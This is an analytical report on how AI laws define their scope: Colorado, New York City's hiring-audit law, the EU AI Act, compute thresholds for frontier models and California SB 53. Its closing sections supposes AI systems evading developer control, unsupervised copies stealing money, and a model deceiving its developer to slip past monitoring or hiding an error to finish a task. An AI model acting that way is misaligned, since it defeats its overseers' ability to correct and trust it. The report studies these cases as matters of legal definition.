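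The draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027. Weiser's office offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber replied that such a statement does not bind the office later and defines neither "egregious" nor "intentional". The objection is fair, because the office answered a complaint about vagueness with another vague standard. The statute's 60-day period for fixing violations gives firmer protection. It is available until 2030 unless the violation was intentional or repeated, according to another Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. An employer that honestly misjudges "materially influence" should therefore get a warning before a lawsuit.

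Final rules still appear not to have been issued, less than a month before the statute takes effect. A rule issued after companies have had to act costs as much to write as any other, but until it is issued, companies pay lawyers to predict how the law will apply, as they would under a standard. An employer may pay for advice on the draft in November and again on the final text in January.

### Vagueness, cost and federal pressure in Colorado

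The lawsuit cannot have caused Colorado's delays, because the state's leaders had wanted to revise the act for almost two years before xAI sued. It may have sped up the replacement, which became law five weeks after the complaint, but legislators were already short of time because their session was due to end in mid-May and the old act was due to take effect on 30 June.

Cost and competition seem to have mattered more than unclear wording in the decision to replace the 2024 act. When Polis signed that act, the reservations quoted in the complaint were about innovation and a patchwork of state laws. The content of the new law also suggests that vagueness was not the main problem. Legislators could have kept the duties and defined the terms, but they removed the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, which were expensive. They also made the new law depend on a "non-de minimis factor",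 which is hardly clearer than a "substantial factor".

Federal officials objected to the act's purpose. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, a December 2025 executive order had already singled out the Colorado act. The Justice Department argued in court that the act would make developers discriminate by race and sex. A clearer definition of "high-risk" would not have resolved that objection. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, a federal proposal still named the old act, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The available evidence does not show how much this pressure influenced Colorado's legislators, who had their own reasons to act.

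Vague terms made the act's cost hard to estimate and gave its opponents an easy argument. But a perfectly clear act with the same duties would probably have faced most of the same opposition.

### Standards that courts and regulators fill in

The main defence of terms such as "reasonable care" is that much of the law already depends on them. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers all have to take reasonable care, and courts have worked out over many cases what that means for each. Colorado's 2024 act also helped companies somewhat by presuming that they had taken reasonable care if they carried out its other duties.

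The hotel company Wyndham tried this defence after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The Federal Trade Commission had sued it under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices without mentioning computers, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument because companies are entitled to relatively little notice of what a civil statute on business conduct requires. The court also pointed out that the commission had published guidance and earlier complaints against other companies, which gave Wyndham examples of what the commission considered unfair.

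The comparison gives more support to vague duties than to vague definitions of scope. A company that knows it must take reasonable care can start by being careful, which will usually meet most of the duty. But if a company does not know whether the law applies to it, it may do nothing, and the applicants it rejects will not know whether they have any rights to claim.

Courts also need a steady supply of cases to clarify a standard. Negligence law gets thousands a year because injured people can sue. Under Colorado's new statute, only the attorney general can sue, and many companies will avoid court by fixing the problem within 60 days. In the EU, the first judgment on the high-risk definition may come years after December 2027. Regulators could partly make up for this by publishing the decisions they reach without a court. If South Korea's ministry published its confirmations with company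 names removed, all tenant-screening vendors could use the answer given to one of them, and the ministry would have far fewer than 5,000 products to examine.

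## How companies and practitioners apply the definitions

Until a court or regulator interprets these definitions, companies must apply them on their own, and there is little evidence on how well they do it. For the EU AI Act, researchers have relied on exercises because the high-risk rules for listed uses don't start until December 2027. New York City has enforced its hiring law since July 2023, so researchers can study what employers did. Most of the employers they checked had published nothing, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those broke the law.

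### Practitioners and the EU's risk classes

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI systems under the EU Act. They built a web questionnaire that follows the Act's steps. It asks whether the Act applies, whether the software is an AI system, whether its use is banned, whether product law or Annex III makes it high-risk, whether an exemption applies, and whether there are transparency duties. All three researchers work at Siemens, but they do not name the company.

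In the first phase, 11 employees each classified a real project while at least two researchers watched. One project involved detecting fights in live video from trains, and another involved controlling the heating and ventilation in buildings. Participants often found it hard to decide whether their software was an "AI system". They also struggled with the term "safety component", partly because the EU's machinery rules define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition may apply it to the AI Act without noticing the difference.

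Participants were more confident when their system had one clear purpose, and struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. When the questionnaire asked about banned practices, several considered how someone might misuse the system rather than its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result.

In the second phase, 67 volunteers completed the questionnaire on their own while the software logged their clicks. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and 9 named the question about product law. To answer it, a practitioner has to know whether any of 20 EU laws covers the product and whether that law requires an outside assessment. The answer depends mostly on the laws for products such as lifts, toys or medical devices, so a better definition of AI would not help much.

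Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. They had no list of correct answers for the 67 systems, so the 46 people who reported no difficulty may still have misclassified their systems. The researchers saw people misclassify systems in the observed sessions but did not report an error rate. Of the 11 participants in those sessions, 10 answered a follow-up survey, and half of the 10 said they felt confident using the tool without help. That share may be too high, because the researchers had sometimes explained a question when a participant asked.

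The results may not apply to other companies. The 67 participants were volunteers at one industrial firm, where product law matters far more than at a bank. A small business might do worse, although the participants worked without the company's lawyers, as many small businesses would. The law has also changed. The Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system after the researchers finished collecting data, and in July 2026 legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" and narrowed the condition about outside assessment. These changes may have removed some of the difficulty, but practitioners still have to know which product laws apply to them.

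### An early attempt by specialists

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, sorted 106 AI systems used in companies into the Act's risk classes. It put 18 percent in the high-risk class and 42 percent outside it, and found the remaining 40 percent unclear. The high-risk share of this sample could therefore have been from 18 to 58 percent. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk.

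These figures are out of date because the institute worked from a draft written before legislators agreed on the four conditions for exempting minor tasks. Its systems were also not a random sample. The 40 percent figure is still informative about the draft, because the people classifying the systems had set out to study the rules and had no product to sell and no deadline. Nobody has published a comparable count using the current text.

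### Asking a language model

A company without a lawyer may ask a chatbot whether its product is high-risk. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems based on large language models on 110 open-ended questions about the EU Act. Five were specialist assistants that their developers had entered in a competition, and three were general-purpose systems included for comparison. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every point on a checklist for that question. When the systems received each question on its own, between 63 and 90 percent of their answers were fully correct.

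Only two of the five specialist assistants beat all three general systems on the overall score, which also measured the quality of legal references, brevity and speed. The eight systems' answers passed 99 percent of the checks for professional tone, so a user cannot judge from the tone whether an answer is right.

The systems failed most often when asked whether software that structures information or removes duplicates for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk, a question about the exemption for minor tasks. The checklist required a clear "no", and the graders typically rejected answers such as "not necessarily". The systems failed in 45 of 48 judgments. A similar question about software that detects patterns in past decisions had 43 failures.

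The better answer to both questions is arguably "not necessarily", because the exemptions never cover software that profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the preference of the checklist's author. One of them wrote the checklist and another reviewed it, so the "correct" classification in the test is sometimes one specialist's opinion.

Other failures look more like real mistakes. One question described a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, licenses an AI system, adjusts it using local data and puts it into service under its own brand. Such a contractor may have a deployer's duties as well as a provider's. In 39 of 48 judgments, the answer failed the criterion that required it to include both sets of duties. The answer from the system that performed best overall included only the provider's duties.

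A language model graded the answers, although a human reviewer agreed with it in all 50 decisions that the researchers checked. The questions use the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, so some of the expected answers are already out of date. All three researchers work for regenold, which organised and paid for the test. The questions describe each product in a few clear sentences, but a real user may not know which facts about the product matter, a difficulty that Schnitzer and colleagues observed.

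### New York City's missing audits

New York City's law requires employers that use a covered hiring or promotion tool to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary of it and notify candidates. The audit compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and races. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large disparities, although other discrimination laws still apply.

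In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
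|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, the trade journalist Fleischer-Black reported an early search that found just five companies' results.

The students could have missed some documents. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants, which the law allows. When Consumer Reports later emailed employers on the researchers' behalf, two replied with audits that the search had missed. Most of the employers were on the list because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the results describe professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant work.

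On the other hand, the sample probably makes published audits look more common than they were. Wright and colleagues had found 14 employers with audits in a pilot search that summer, and they added the employers from the pilot to their list. After exclusions, the list had 511 employers, and they drew the 391 from it at random. If all 14 were still on the list, about 11 would be expected in the sample, and those could account for more than half of the 18 audits in the table.

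### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law, or the law may not apply to it. Whether the law applies often depends on whether the tool's output outweighs every other criterion, which outsiders cannot see.

Suppose two employers buy the same ranking program. The first gives the ranking 60 percent of the weight and the interview 40 percent, while the second does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit. If neither posts one, an applicant to both companies sees similar application forms and no audit results from either. To find the violation, an investigator would need the first company's scoring rules and some evidence that recruiters follow them. The company does not have to file those rules with the city or explain why it thinks the law doesn't apply.

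Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot conclude that there is a violation. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 253 had posted no audit. The share of covered employers that had met the duty to post one could be anywhere from about 5 percent (14 of 267), if all 253 used a covered tool, to 100 percent, if none did.

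The same uncertainty affects enforcement. A rejected applicant who suspects that software was involved can't tell whether they have grounds for a complaint, and few people will complain about a missing document that the law may not require.

### The state auditors' review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75 percent never reached the department. Staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly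 broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that offers help with these audits.)

The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality, the independence of the company's auditor and how the company posted the results.

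The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so these figures do not represent employers in general. The 17 potential violations suggest that many published audits are defective and that the department's checks were poor. The sample excludes employers that published no audit, where the most serious violations would be.

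According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the auditors found that the department had arranged for the city's technology office to help it evaluate tools, but did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool was covered. This matters because employers were applying a difficult definition on their own, and the department was the agency that could have corrected their mistakes.

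The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but it does little to show that employers are complying, because an agency that waits for complaints under this definition would see very little evidence even if most covered employers were breaking the law.

### Weighing the explanations

**Some employers might not be using tools that the law covers.** One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that employers were pulling back from these tools. Surveys show that AI is common in recruitment, but vendors also sell software that schedules interviews or summarises résumés. Wright and colleagues knew of no reliable figure for the use of tools that the law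 covers. Some of the 253 employers therefore had nothing to audit, but their number is unknown.

**The definition may be too narrow.** Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the most direct evidence available, but the reported figures do not separate employers that have no such tool from those that have one and give it too little weight for the law to apply. Employers that knew they were breaking the law also had little reason to reply.

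Some employers seem to have misread the definition. A few posted statements that they do not rely solely on automated tools, but the law still applies if the tool counts for more than any other factor. Columbia News Service made the same mistake when it described the law as applying to employers that depend solely on AI. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. It may have complied to be safe, so even the 18 published audits do not show how many employers considered themselves covered.

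**Employers may not know about the law.** This is probably the weakest explanation for the employers in the study, which included many of the country's leading internship providers. Such companies usually have lawyers who follow new employment rules. Ignorance is more plausible for a restaurant or shop with 20 staff, but the sample was unlikely to include such businesses. Applicants' ignorance of the law may matter more. Even after an hour of training, the students found the documents hard to locate or to tell apart from diversity reports and privacy notices.

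Weak enforcement may encourage employers to ignore the law. The state auditors' findings support this, although they cannot show what employers were thinking. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost as much as $547,500, but an employer that expects no inspection can disregard that figure.

**Employers may be hiding bad results.** The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8.

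Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer removed an audit that contained two low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it, because the audit could help someone sue for discrimination, and the damages could exceed the city's fine. If this is an important reason audits go unpublished, a clearer definition would not be enough, because these employers already know that the law covers them.

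The narrow definition and weak enforcement most likely reinforce each other. Because coverage depends on internal hiring practices, each investigation takes more work than checking a website, and an agency with few staff will do fewer of them. Employers can then interpret the definition in their own favor with little risk that anyone will check. The evidence cannot show how much each factor contributes.

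Random inspections could narrow the range of possible compliance rates. Suppose the city picked 100 employers that had posted no audit and examined their software and scoring rules. If 30 of them used covered tools, then about 76 of the 253 employers in the study would also be using covered tools without a posted audit, and the compliance rate would be 14 out of 90, or about 16 percent. The 30 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the estimated compliance rate would be much more precise than the current range of 5 to 100 percent.

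Wright and colleagues suggest changing the definition instead, so that it covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also require employers to publish audits in one common database. The two employers in the earlier example would then have the same duty, and an investigator would only have to show that they use the program. As under the EU Act, employers whose recruiters barely look at the ranking would have duties too.

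### What the city has done since

The department agreed to adopt ten of the state auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had identified. These were the measures most likely to reveal what employers without published audits are doing. The state auditors concluded that the department had the power to investigate proactively but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

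Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner in 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A new research and analytics division should make it easier to investigate software. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

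The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. None of these steps changes the definition or who applies it first. As of early December 2026, no fine under the hiring law appears to have been made public, and it is unclear whether Levine will reverse the department's refusal to look for violations without a complaint.

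### What New York's experience suggests about other laws

New York's experience is most relevant to laws that apply only when an employer uses a tool in a certain way. Connecticut's employment duties apply when the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, and Colorado's apply when it "materially influences" one. Employers in both states will have to judge whether their use meets the test, and outsiders cannot see that judgment, so researchers who search websites there are likely to have the same problem as in New York. Colorado's draft presumption of material influence would help investigators once an investigation begins, but it would not help them decide whom to investigate.

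Low publication rates in New York do not predict low compliance elsewhere. Colorado and Connecticut do not require employers to publish bias audits, so employers there have less incriminating material to hide. A state attorney general also has different powers and resources from a city agency. The Cornell search took place in the first months of New York's law, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

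The EU's high-risk rules differ more, because two employers with the same ranking program should face the same classification. Authorities can also start from the register of exempted systems. The more likely problem in the EU is that a practitioner misreads a term and nobody notices, as Schnitzer and colleagues observed.

Illinois could be a useful comparison. Cunningham and Witt report that employers there have had to tell employees since January 2026 when they use AI for hiring and other employment purposes, although as of June the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices. If a national company discloses that it uses a ranking program in Chicago but posts no audit in New York, researchers could conclude that it does use such software, though it might have switched the program off for New York jobs.

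### South Korea and Texas

The South Korean and Texas laws have applied since January 2026, but there is no comparable evidence from either yet. No enforcement case under either law appears to have become public by early December.

South Korea's government had promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the absence of fines is not evidence of how well companies classify their systems. The science ministry confirms whether a system is high-impact when a company asks. If it published the number of requests and how often officials disagreed with the company's own assessment, those figures would be direct evidence of how accurately companies apply a legal definition, though only for companies that had doubts and chose to ask.

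Texas will produce less evidence about classification because its law has no high-risk category. Some cases may also end without becoming public, because companies have 60 days to fix a violation. A year without lawsuits could mean that companies obeyed the law, that nobody complained, or that companies fixed violations in time.

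## How frontier laws define covered models and catastrophic harm

Frontier laws leave companies less room to argue about scope than New York City's hiring law does, because their coverage depends on figures in a developer's own records. California, New York and Illinois use training computation and annual revenue to decide who has duties, and the EU starts from computation. The state laws also set numerical thresholds for the harm they address. The duties are much less exact, because they mostly let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

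### Who is covered

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so some duties can apply before the model exists. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

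The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law has no academic exemption and no express geographical limit, so it may apply to developers outside California.

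The EU sets its threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. There is no revenue test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

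South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes separate safety duties on AI systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold set by decree. These duties apply whether or not the system is "high-impact".

A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but it can also spare a well-funded new one. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, earns $40 million and trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In California it must publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or its risk assessments. The civil penalties in the California and New York texts apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would face none under those provisions even if it failed to report an incident. (In California, its safety staff could still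 sue if it punished them for raising concerns.)

Outsiders can tell who is covered more easily than under the hiring laws. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A company missing from the list may be covered but have failed to file, but outsiders can estimate its revenue and the size of its models much more easily than the weight a recruiter gives to a ranking.

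### A worked estimate

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training computation, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware. The usual formula for the first is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The factor is 6 because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter.

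Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The hardware gives a check. If the developer used 16,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip could do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the chips averaged 35 percent of that speed, the total is:

16,000 × 8,640,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

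The model's training compute is nearly five times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. If the developer then uses another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, the total reaches 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The model would then be a frontier model in all three states, because their definitions add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.

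The definitions are less clear if a second company does the reinforcement learning. The combined computation still makes the result a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold, and neither company used that much, so read literally, the definitions leave this model without a frontier developer. A regulator could answer that the threshold includes the original run, so the first company's computation counts toward the second company's total. But under that reading, a university spin-off that spent a few thousand dollars adjusting a very large open model would also become a frontier developer, which would be an odd result.

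The EU is clearer about companies that modify other companies' models. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's guidelines treat such a company as a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For the model in the example, that is 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the company cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A company without the original figure can therefore become a provider by making a smaller modification.

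The guidelines also use training computation to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The indicative threshold is 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission compared eight models that had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train.

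### What computation misses

Training computation is a proxy for what a model can do, but the same ability takes less computation each year as developers find better training methods and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if a model takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, an equally capable model would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and fall outside all three state laws. In four years it would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and fall below the EU's threshold as well.

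Excluding a model once it is no longer at the frontier makes sense if the danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, but not if it comes from a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent. That ability is as dangerous in the tenth model to have it as in the first. California's legislators acknowledged this in their findings, warning that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

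Computation used after training is harder to count. The state definitions include reinforcement learning, but they don't mention the computation used to run a model. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to produce one token. If it produces 10 million tokens while working on a single problem, that takes 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a millionth of what its training took. Yet the model may then solve problems that it fails when it answers immediately. The definitions also don't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If only the small model's own training counts, the small model can gain much of the large model's ability and stay below the threshold.

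The EU's threshold could also cover too many models as training runs grow. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the code in 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computation, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure.

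The Commission can change its threshold by delegated act. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can enact them. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

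Computation meets the first two of those criteria well and the third fairly well. A developer has to plan and pay for its chips in advance, and a large training run leaves bills and records that are hard to hide from an investigator. That is the best reason to keep computation as the first test, even though it is a poor measure of danger.

### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He meant it for shared safety standards between companies, not as a legal definition. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) presented it as a possible way to coordinate a slowdown. But any agreed limit on AI faces the same difficulty as a statutory threshold, because someone has to decide which models exceed it.

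The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

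Under the proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then made a broader call for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has one clear advantage over computation as a measure, which is that it stays the same if a developer finds a way to produce the same model with a fifth of the computation. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

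Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two main objections. The first was that each company measures on its own code, so the scales are not comparable. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a company could score better simply because its programmers copy from one another. The obvious remedy is a common test set held by an outsider, who would then need access to every company's unreleased models. The Rupture Brief noted that neither OpenAI essay provided for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post raised the idea of evaluators working inside the companies.

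Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that companies measure perplexity after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that now accounts for much of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

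Computation, as the states define it, includes reinforcement learning but does not reflect better methods. Perplexity does reflect them, but it is measured before reinforcement learning begins. It also does worse on California's criteria, because before training a developer can only predict it, and outsiders cannot check a score on private code. Perplexity would make more sense as an additional ground for covering a model than as a replacement for computation. The EU could already use it that way, since Article 51 lets the Commission add indicators and benchmarks.

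### Catastrophic risk in California's law

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to very large harm from a single incident, in one of three ways.

The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes data and money in a bank account, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. Lost business may not count either. An attack that closed a port for a month without ruining any cargo could cost the economy more than $1 billion while doing very little damage to anyone's property.

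The harm must also arise from a single incident, and the law doesn't define "incident". If copies of a model, running unsupervised, stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over six months, the losses would total $1.2 billion. A prosecutor would argue that the whole campaign was one incident, while the developer would argue that each theft was a separate incident.

The three routes are:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
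- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second route covers cyberattacks only when no person meaningfully supervises the model. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step to disable a hospital network, the attack falls outside the definition, even though the patients are in just as much danger. The first route has no such condition, so the law covers human misuse of a model for weapons but mostly not for hacking.

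The list of crimes raises a different problem, because murder and theft depend on the offender's intent. The legal test is whether the conduct would be one of these crimes if a human had done it, but that doesn't establish what the hypothetical human intended. Accidents are easier to classify. If an agent that runs a dam misreads a sensor and floods a town, a human operator who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder, so the flood is outside the definition unless the agent had escaped someone's control.

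The causal requirements are looser than the rest of the definition. A model need only contribute materially to the harm, and the developer's "storage" of a model is enough, which matters if someone steals it. The text sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk. If a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help to kill 5,000 people, few people would call the risk immaterial, even though the expected toll is only half a death a year.

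The law excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from lawful federal activity. The second is risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The word "form" matters because a model could assemble instructions for making a toxin from steps scattered across 40 scientific papers. The finished instructions would not be public, even though each fact in them was. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. This exclusion repeats a condition already in the definition.

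| Hypothetical case | Is it within the definition? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a student expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes, unless similar instructions were public | "expert-level assistance" |
| The same attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 15 | No | "more than 50 people" |
| A gang supervises a model's attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die | Probably not | "no meaningful human oversight" |
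| Unsupervised copies steal $1.2 billion from 600,000 people | Doubtful | "single incident" |
| An agent makes a mistake at a dam, and 200 people drown | Probably not | The list of crimes |
| News of a dangerous model wipes $40 billion off its developer's shares | No | The exclusion for equity |

The table describes each case by the harm that results, but the definition concerns risks, so a developer has to assess the chance of the first case in advance, without knowing how many people would die.

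### Critical safety incidents

A separate definition decides what a developer must report. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned values that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
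- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three require somebody to have suffered harm. This requirement was added late, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. Its effect is clearest for theft. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in March and nobody is hurt, the developer has nothing to report under this definition. If the thieves use the model to injure someone in November, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers the connection, which it may never do. A report would be most useful in March, when the state could still warn likely targets.

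The threshold for injury is much lower for a critical safety incident than for a catastrophic risk. One person's broken arm is enough if it results from a developer losing control of a model. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that a model that ignored an instruction for ten minutes was faulty rather than out of control.

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm to people or property. It doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so developers don't have to report those results from their own safety tests. Deception during ordinary work, or in a test of something else, could count, but only if it also demonstrates a higher catastrophic risk. If a model hides an error from its developer to finish a task, it has used a deceptive technique, but the developer will usually be able to argue that the risk of mass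 casualties hasn't increased.

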